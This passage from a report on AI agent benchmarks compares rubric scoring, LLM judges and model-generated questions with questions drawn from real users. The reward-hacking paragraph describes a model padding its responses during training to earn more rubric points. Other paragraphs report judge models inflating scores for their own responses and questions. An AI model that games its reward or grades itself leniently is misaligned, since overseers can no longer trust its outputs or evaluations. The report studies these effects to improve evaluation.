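Comparing whole responses gives better evidence that a rubric contains the right items, because agreement on individual items can be high even when they are the wrong ones. The audited scores agreed with experts' preferences on 73.3% of random pairs, compared with 67.8% for the rubric alone. Two experts agreed with each other on about 71%. When the audit reversed the ranking of two responses, experts agreed with the audited score 66.1% of the time and with the original score 19.9%.

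### Rubrics for everyday and commercial work

*AgentIF-OneDay* has 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, many of which involve files. In one, the agent has to read a PDF of trade-in values and phone plans to find the cheapest way to buy a new iPhone. The tasks have 767 scoring points in total. An agent's score on a task is its bonus points minus its penalties, divided by the maximum, with a minimum score of zero. An agent that earns 8 of 10 points and triggers a 3-point penalty therefore scores 50%.

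The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, can view finished web pages and search for facts that may have changed. Its verdicts matched people's on 80.1% of 171 criteria from 28 tasks. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched on only 63.8%, so the choice of judge matters a lot. Models' and people's verdicts often differed on abstract qualities such as "conciseness" and "design sense". The top three agents scored 64.5%, 63.5% and 62.6%, close enough that judging errors could change their order.

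*AgentIF-OneDay* uses rubrics but mostly avoids subjective requests. Its guidelines for human contributors require a single correct answer. When a model generated a vague task, such as analysing market trends, the builders dropped it or replaced it with something like calculating a growth rate. The 80.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can judge advice.

Lu and colleagues kept more of the ambiguity in AlphaEval's 94 tasks. They spent about a month with each of the seven partner companies to agree on tasks and criteria, which they then revised three or four times. Each task combines at least two kinds of scoring. For example, a program checks whether a procurement plan meets its constraints at the lowest cost, an automated browser tries out a mobile app's features, and an LLM judge applies a weighted rubric to a research report.

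On 1,000 rubric verdicts, the LLM judge agreed with a strict expert 85.0% of the time and with a lenient one 89.7%. The two experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. Several companies also raised their standards during the project as agents improved. Builders who update a rubric need to rescore old responses before comparing them with new ones. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100, but newer models may do better.

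AlphaEval's recruitment tasks score subjective requests against a fixed answer. In one, the agent must pick six of 24 applicants for an internship, partly on their "passion for cutting-edge technology". The gold answer is the company's actual interview list. If that list also had six names, picking at random would give an average F1 of 25%. Across all the recruitment tasks, the agents averaged 30%. They may have judged the applicants badly, or they may have picked good candidates whom the company passed over.

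### The case against rubrics

Defenders of checkable answers object that an LLM judge adds errors. The agreement figures above suggest that good judges disagree with experts about as often as experts disagree with one another. That should be accurate enough to detect large differences between agents, but not gaps of a point or two. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) reduces the noise by keeping only rubric items on which three models give the same verdict. Human experts were also split on 60.2% of the items where the models disagreed. Dropping these items makes the scores more reliable, but, like screening out subjective requests, it also removes many of the points that experts dispute.

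A second objection is that judges reward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher. But one model's answers were more than twice as long as another's, and the two models' average scores were almost the same (0.868 and 0.875). This suggests that the judges rewarded answers for meeting more of the criteria, not for length itself. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judge models favoured responses with added filler, while Claude slightly penalised them.

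Rewarding coverage can still make responses longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's responses nearly tripled in length while it trained on rubric scores. Longer responses met more of the rubric items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether responses met the items that required something to be absent. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) corrects for length by lowering the scores of long responses and raising those of short ones. But it uses one reference length for a whole group of questions, so it could penalise a response to a question that needs more detail. *AgenticFinBench*'s audit discourages padding more selectively, because extra claims lower the score only if they are wrong.

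The evidence that judges favour their own style is stronger. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the response was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by almost 11 points relative to a panel of models, and GPT-5 raised its own by more than 4. The bias was worse on negative criteria and on criteria about communication. Using several judges reduced it but didn't remove it.

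Hiding the models' names doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, telling judges which model had written each answer hardly changed the bias. The size of the bias varies, though. NashNova Research had another company's model rejudge its rubric items and found almost no sign that DeepSeek favoured its own responses. But that check reused the rubrics DeepSeek had drafted, so it couldn't detect items that happened to suit DeepSeek's way of answering.

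Finally, a rubric reflects its author's taste. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) makes this point about school writing, where a higher total shows only that an essay has more of what the rubric rewards. Suppose a reply to the Nvidia question defines the price-earnings ratio, uses Nvidia to explain that the price can rise with earnings, and gives the formula and a short numerical example. That may be all the user wanted, but by the published weights it would earn only about 34 of the 100 points, plus a few more if the judge is generous. The other points are for topics such as interest rates, competition and different ways of measuring earnings.

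The penalties also involve taste. One user asked for a comparison of two gold investments, and the response suggested how most people might divide their money between them. The audit found no hallucinations, but giving specific proportions counted as a critical error, which lowered the score from 89.89 to 60. A user who wanted a concrete suggestion might object to that penalty even if a regulator approved of it.

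### What fixed answers leave out

Defenders of rubrics reply that keeping only requests with checkable answers removes much of what people want from agents. The section on screening describes a finding that supports them, that 60% of requests for information were analytical, although some of those requests did have checkable answers. In *AgenticFinBench*, 150 of the 230 questions need analysis or a decision, and only 14 need just data or a calculation.

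Leaving out the harder questions would also change which agent looks best. Even after the audit, DeepSeek in Pi came first on both of the simpler levels but only eighth on the most complex one. Some of the simpler questions have no fixed answer, so this isn't a direct test of the filter, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent that looks up facts well will also give good advice. The section on screening expresses the same uncertainty as a bound on overall success.

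Rubrics don't make every request usable. NashNova Research still removed 41 requests for guaranteed returns, price predictions or specific trade prices, and another 950 that depended on relative dates.

### Choosing between the methods

On this evidence, a rubric is worth its extra error when experts largely agree on what a good response should contain. If they don't, a precise score will mostly measure the author's preferences. Builders can test this on each type of request before writing the full benchmark:

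1. **Convert** the request if adding a detail that the user took for granted gives it a fixed answer.
2. Otherwise, have two experts separately list what a good response must do, then mark a few responses against a combined list. If their lists and verdicts mostly match, **use a rubric** and check the facts separately.
3. If the experts can't agree on a list but usually prefer the same response, have people **compare responses side by side**. StepFun did this for 70 open-ended questions, after finding that marks out of ten varied too much between evaluators.
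4. **Discard** the request if the experts don't agree on that either, or if nobody can get the evidence needed to judge it. Record how many requests of each kind this removes.

Scoring the boiler request would require two of these methods. Adding a country and a date would give the question about grants a fixed answer, and engineers could write a rubric for comparing a repair with a heat pump. That rubric should accept either recommendation if the reasons are sound.

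## Using questions written entirely by language models instead

A language model can write benchmark questions without user requests by gathering evidence first and then writing a question that the evidence answers. There are no private messages to protect, and a new set of questions can be ready within days. But, as the first section explained, such questions don't show what people need.

### Growing a research task from a simple question

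Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, turned simple factual questions into 500 research tasks. They sampled 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of short questions with answers in Wikipedia. One model, GPT-5.5, then played three roles in turn:

1. The explorer tries to answer the current question with a search tool and a page reader, and keeps a record of what it finds.
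2. The formaliser takes whatever helps to answer the question from that record and arranges it as a graph of steps. Some steps find a fact, while others draw a conclusion from earlier steps. Each step has checkpoints, which are the specific results a good answer should contain, and these make up the rubric.
3. The challenger looks for related material that the explorer found but the graph doesn't use, and writes a harder question that also covers this material. It doesn't see the checkpoints, which makes it less likely to give away the answers.

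The explorer then starts on the new question. The loop ends when the graph stays the same for two rounds in a row. The loop took 14 rounds and 265 tool calls on average, and the finished tasks have about 21 steps and 105 checkpoints each.

Even this method starts with a real request, but the final task keeps little of it. One of the starting questions was "which legislation was responsible for changing the voting age in the united states brainly". It came from NQ-Open, which is drawn from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Brainly is a homework website, so the person searching was probably a student who needed the name of one constitutional amendment. The final task asks how the amendment passed through Congress and the states, when it took effect compared with when an official certified it, and why an ordinary law wasn't enough.

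The rubric's weights come from the graph. Each final step, meaning one that no other step depends on, starts with an equal weight. Every step then adds a share of its own weight to each step it depends on, and the program scales the results to add up to 1. If $w_v$ is the weight of step $v$ and $s_v$ is the share of its checkpoints that a response meets, the score is

$$\sum_v w_v s_v.$$

Suppose facts A and B support conclusion C, and fact D stands alone. C and D start with 1/2 each, and C adds 1/4 to both A and B. The total is now 1.5, so after scaling, C and D count for 1/3 each and A and B for 1/6 each.

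This rule can produce odd priorities. In the voting-age task, naming the amendment is worth 1% of the score. Six steps about its passage through Congress and on to the states are worth 54%, with checkpoints for details such as who introduced the House version and when. The three steps that explain why an ordinary law wasn't enough are worth only 8%, although that is one of the main parts of the question.

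Wang and colleagues also wrote a short, everyday version of each question and scored the answers with the same rubric. Agents scored about 0.16 lower on these versions on average. The researchers conclude that agents rely on explicit guidance but, as in *RealSWE*, some of the drop is probably because the rubric scores answers on details that the short question gives agents no reason to mention.

### Questions that link several groups of sources

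*iAgentBench* uses a different method to make questions that should require more than one source to answer. It takes its topics from GDELT, a project that catalogues news from around the world. News coverage is only a rough guide to what people would ask an agent, but it keeps the topics current.

For each topic, the software collects web pages and a language model extracts claims from them. A clustering algorithm groups related claims into themes, and the software picks out "connectors", claims that link one theme to another. A model then receives summaries of two or three themes, along with their connectors, and writes a one-sentence question with a short answer.

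In an invented example, one theme is a dock strike and the other is a car factory in Velmere that has stopped production. The connector is a claim that the factory ran out of gearboxes because a shipment was stuck at the docks. The model might generate the question "Which part did the Velmere car factory run out of because of the dock strike?"

Three other models act as judges and check that removing either theme or the connector makes the question unanswerable or ambiguous. A majority must accept the question, but any one judge can reject it if it lacks evidence, has more than one answer, or is mere trivia.

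### What the builder knows, and what can still go wrong

Both methods produce the answer before the final question, much as BrowseComp's annotators did. The builder therefore has evidence for the answer from the start. But this guarantees only that the collected evidence supports the answer, so three kinds of fault are still possible.

The question may have a second valid answer. Another newspaper might report that the Velmere factory also ran out of wiring. The judges see only the evidence the question came from, so they would accept "gearboxes" as the single best answer, and an agent that found the other report and answered "wiring" would be marked wrong.

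A source may also be wrong. If the factory later corrects its statement to say that the missing part was the clutch, the gold answer is false even though the model used its evidence correctly. Wang and colleagues tell the formaliser to prefer leaving a fact out when sources conflict, but this helps only if the explorer has found both sources.

Finally, an agent may be able to answer the question with little research. The judges check that the question needs both themes, but one newspaper article may cover the strike, the factory and the gearboxes, so a single search could be enough. The agent might even answer without searching, by guessing or from what it learned in training.

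The results for *iAgentBench* suggest that models can often answer its questions from memory or by guessing. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 58.4% of 500 questions correctly, and with search results it answered only 64.8%. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, search results raised its score from 24.0% to 74.0%. The comparison is a little unfair because SimpleQA's builders chose questions that earlier models got wrong. Still, a question that a model can answer without evidence is a weak test of how well it combines evidence. Wang and colleagues' tasks partly share this weakness, since GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.86 with tools and 0.68 without them.

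Builders can avoid some of these faults by using a closed set of data. If the answer is the average of a column in a supplied file, a program can calculate it and no other source can contradict it. Questions about the open web need a further check, such as having people or agents search for other answers without seeing the first one.

### MiroEval: a direct comparison

*MiroEval* tested the same 13 research systems on 35 text questions derived from user requests and 35 that a model generated, so the two sets can be compared.

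MiroMind, the company behind the benchmark, based the user-derived questions on requests from a closed test of its research agent. Software removed private material and replaced the names of people and organisations with similar ones. A language model then rewrote each request using one of six strategies meant to produce easy, medium and hard questions. MiroMind states that no original user query appears in the benchmark in any form.

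For the generated set, a model received recent headlines on 12 topics, along with anonymised examples of real user requests, and wrote 15 questions per topic. Most of these didn't survive the filters:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| A model writes questions | 180 |
| A web search finds at least three results from two or more sites | 152 |
| A model judges that the question needs research | 96 |
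| A model's attempt without search is inadequate | 50 |
| People choose the final set | 35 |

Three annotators then judged a sample of questions from each source. They rated 94% of the user-derived questions and 90% of the generated ones as valid research tasks that needed a web search. With 50 questions in each sample, that would be a difference of only two questions. The annotators judged only the questions, because *MiroEval* scores reports with rubrics and fact checks.

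These are the systems' overall scores on the two sets:

| System | User-derived | Rank | Generated | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.0 | 1 | 79.0 | 2 | 1 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.4 | 2 | 76.6 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.2 | 3 | 79.3 | 1 | 4 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 71.5 | 4 | 74.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 5 | 71.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5 | 6 | 69.5 | 6 | 0 |
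| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 7 | 68.0 | 9 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 65.5 | 8 | 69.3 | 7 | 1 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 63.2 | 9 | 64.9 | 11 | 4 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 62.9 | 10.5 | 68.7 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Grok | 62.9 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 13 | 6.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 62.3 | 12 | 67.1 | 10 | 4 |
| Doubao | 57.3 | 13 | 64.0 | 12 | 1 |
| **Average or total** | **67.2** | | **70.0** | | **32.5** |

Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ systems and rank differences $d_i$,

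$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 32.5}{13\times 168} \approx 0.91.$$

The formula is very slightly off when there are ties, but here the effect is negligible.

A correlation of 0.91 is high, and *MiroEval* concludes that generated questions are a reasonable proxy for real ones. But much of the agreement comes from the large gap between the best systems and the rest. Among the seven systems ranked lowest on the user-derived questions, the correlation is only about 0.53. Correlations usually fall when the systems are closer together, but people often need a benchmark to choose between similar systems.

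Grok's score fell by 5.2 points on the generated questions, while the other 12 systems all improved. Most of the drop came from its research process score, which fell from 63.4 to 53.4. Someone who tested only on generated questions would have ranked Grok last, well behind Doubao, even though Grok scored higher than Doubao on the questions derived from users.

The generated questions seem easier, with average scores 2.8 points higher. The largest difference is in factual accuracy, at about five points. *MiroEval* suggests that this is because recent news is easier to verify than the niche topics users ask about. Rewriting the user questions may also have contributed, since some were deliberately given contradictions or false premises, and swapping names can make facts harder to find.

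Chance could also explain the 2.8 points. If a system's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of an average over 35 questions would be about 2.5 points, and that of the difference between two such averages about 3.6. The scores of 12 systems moved in the same direction, but this is only weak evidence against chance because the systems all answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would raise nearly all of their scores.

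The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate real from synthetic questions. A language model rewrote the real requests, and real requests served as examples for the synthetic questions, which probably makes the two sets more alike. MiroMind also makes the MiroThinker systems, one of which ranks first overall. That system leads on the questions derived from MiroMind users' requests but comes second to OpenAI Deep Research, by 0.3 points, on the generated ones. Without the three MiroThinker systems, the correlation between the rankings on the two sets falls to about 0.84.

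### When the rankings agree

Other studies suggest that agreement depends on the kind of systems being compared. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that retrieve passages from a collection of documents and give them to a language model. It used four collections, each with about 100 human questions and 100 written by GPT-4o. Two of the human sets came from questions that people had asked a company's internal assistants, and an expert had filtered these questions.

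When the systems differed only in how they looked up passages, the two kinds of question ranked them similarly. When they differed in the language model, the rankings often disagreed and on some measures were partly reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's questions set a different kind of task and that its style may favour some models. Their experiment was small, with four look-up methods and at most five models, all now old. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

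*YourBench* (2025) used models to generate new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models tested ranked in the same order by average score on both versions, but the rank correlation for individual subjects was only about 0.30. A generated benchmark may therefore show which model is best overall but not which is best at a particular subject, such as law. This result shows only that a model can imitate an exam, because MMLU's questions didn't come from users either.

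The results also depend on which model writes the questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a rank correlation with a human-written benchmark of 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, but 0.74 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The GPT-4.1 mini questions also made models look more capable than the human-written questions did.

Methods can rank in the same order on synthetic and realistic queries but still score differently. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) tests methods for finding a suitable AI agent for a task. The stronger methods did better on both kinds of query, but every method scored lower on the realistic ones, partly because there may be no suitable agent for a real request. Synthetic queries avoid this problem because their writer starts with an answer.

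Synthetic questions can miss requests that the available documents can't answer. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with questions people had submitted in a survey about subjects such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the people's questions needed live data or a refusal. A benchmark in which every question has an answer in the documents can't test whether an agent will admit that it doesn't know.

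### Models favouring their own questions

A model may also have an advantage on questions it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write translation tests and score the answers. The bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Writing the test and scoring the answers both contributed to the bias, and the two effects reinforced each other. More varied source texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with open-ended tasks like those on Chatbot Arena. On both tasks it examined, *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on their own questions.

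The advantage can extend to other systems built on the same model. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined search systems that had answered 51 real queries, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 written by an older model, T5. Nearly all kinds of system scored higher on the synthetic queries, and GPT-based systems gained the most from GPT-4's queries and relevance judgements. The ranking of systems changed less than their scores did. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few synthetic queries.

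It is hard to tell whether this affects Wang and colleagues' tasks, since GPT-5.5 wrote both the detailed questions and the short versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company, came first on the detailed questions with 0.86, ahead of two models with 0.83. But it didn't lead on the short versions, where five models scored 0.67 or 0.68, and a strong advantage for models from the same company should probably have appeared there too.

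Using models from several companies to write the questions is a sensible precaution, as long as the builder publishes separate scores for the questions each model wrote. Readers can then see whether models do best on their own company's questions, a bias that a single combined score would hide.

### How often generated questions are faulty

Error rates depend heavily on when someone counts them. For *PaperArena*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote first drafts of 2,875 questions about 100 AI papers from 2025, and experts with PhDs kept 784 (27%). They discarded questions that the paper's abstract already answered, that were logically flawed, or that the paper didn't support. The experts also wanted a balanced mix of tools, so the 73% they discarded weren't necessarily all wrong.

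The experts rewrote the remaining questions, many of which read like instructions to look at a particular table. Removing the reference to the table made a question sound more natural and forced the agent to find the table itself. The experts then traced each answer to its evidence in the paper. The resulting questions combine the models' ideas with the experts' judgment of what makes a good question, but the experts could only choose among ideas the models had generated.

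At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues report almost no faults. Three researchers reviewed 100 of the finished tasks on 11 criteria and gave none a poor rating. They also judged all 10,695 checkpoints in those tasks to be reliable. With a sample of 100, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be very good.

However, the reviewers assessed evidence and answers that the model had already prepared, so they may have confirmed every fact without noticing that an equally good answer was missing. Reviewers would be more likely to notice ambiguities if they researched each question independently, as for *DeepSearchQA*. The low rate is also for tasks that had been revised many times, so it isn't a fair estimate for questions that a model writes in one attempt.

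### Combining real searches into longer requests

In *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries* (2026), Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues started with real search queries but used language models to combine them. Their software grouped short queries with similar meanings and treated each group as if one person had typed it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each turned the group into a request of two or three sentences, then rewrote each other's version. A person picked the best of the four results. This produced 105 requests for the 2025 edition of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

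To test whether the generated requests seemed human-written, the team rewrote 25 of them in the style of an older TREC collection and mixed them with 25 human-written ones. Three people tried to tell them apart. By majority vote, they judged 11 of the 25 generated requests (44%) to be human-written and correctly identified 19 of the 25 human ones.

This shows that a model can imitate the style of a request, but not that anyone would have made it. One group contained queries about nation building, grassroots organisations and the meaning of "community" in science, and the resulting request covered all three. The original queries may well have come from people who had nothing in common except their use of the word "community". Grouping queries from a single person's session would be more realistic, but it would require logs that identify sessions, which would bring back some of the privacy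 problems.

### Comparing the two methods

*SearchArt* (2026), which describes how to train search agents, acknowledges that long synthetic search questions can differ substantially from everyday needs. Its example of a more realistic question is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with one 32-inch monitor for programming, spreadsheets and some gaming. A person might well ask that, but the answer depends partly on taste. Making synthetic questions more realistic can therefore bring back the scoring problems they were meant to avoid.

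The table gives one piece of evidence for each method on each of seven points. Some figures measure different things, so they are not all directly comparable.

| | Questions from users | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Wong and colleagues: 2.33 hours for a person to answer one question | Wang and colleagues: about $20 per published task, before human review |
| Renewal | Li and colleagues: repeatable, but each round needs annotators | Wang and colleagues: 500 tasks in about 168 hours |
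| Privacy | Brueckner and colleagues: the team can't publish the tasks | *iAgentBench*: public web sources, with the evidence released |
| Coverage | *Beyond Benchmark Scores*: requests concentrate on a few pages | *Beyond Benchmark Scores*: questions cover the whole collection |
| Realism | Van Elburg and colleagues: real questions are often general or vague | *SearchArt*: questions can differ substantially from everyday needs |
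| Difficulty | *MiroEval*: average score 67.2 | *MiroEval*: average score 70.0 |
| Label error | OpenAI: about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken | Wang and colleagues: no poor ratings in a review of 100 tasks |

The cost of review reduces the savings from generating tasks with a language model. Wang and colleagues spent about $10,000 on construction, and reviewing 100 of the 500 tasks took 182 hours. At that rate, reviewing all 500 would take 910 hours, and the reviewers' pay could easily exceed the cost of generating the tasks. A builder who skips the review saves a lot of money but doesn't know how many answers are wrong.

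The figures for label error are the least comparable. OpenAI looked for reasons good solutions failed in a benchmark built from software projects, whereas Wang and colleagues' reviewers rated tasks on a list of quality criteria. The same people would have to audit both kinds of question in the same way to show which has more errors.

A benchmark isn't necessarily weaker because its requests concentrate on a few pages. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on people's questions and 0.233 on generated ones, so a sample of real questions can reward a system that makes little use of the question. But if people mostly want those five pages, a system that fails to find them is a bad product, however well it handles the rest of the collection.

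### Which to use

Generated questions are the better choice for tests that a team runs often while developing a system. If the team changes how an agent looks up documents, a few hundred generated questions should usually show whether the change helped. Generated questions are also useful before a product has any users, for documents that people rarely ask about, and for testing one skill at a time. A team that wants to know whether an agent can combine two sources can generate 200 questions that require it, while a log of real requests may contain only a handful.

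Questions from users are safer for choosing between language models, particularly if the models perform similarly or one of them comes from the company whose model would write the questions. User questions are also necessary for estimating how often an agent will satisfy its users, because synthetic questions, however many there are, can't show what share of real requests are vague, need live data or have no answer.

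Many teams will want both kinds of questions. They could use generated questions for routine tests and keep a smaller set from users for decisions such as which model to buy. Before relying on the generated set, they should run several systems of similar ability on both sets and check whether the systems rank in the same order on each. Including a much weaker system will raise the correlation between the two sets of scores without showing that the generated set can separate the good systems.

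If real requests are too private to publish, models can write public substitutes with the same mix of subjects and tasks, and the team can check these against the private originals. Experts should still remove faulty questions, as they did for *PaperArena*. The real and generated questions also need separate scores. Grok's combined text score in *MiroEval* is 60.3, but it scored 62.9 on the user-derived questions and 57.7 on the generated ones.
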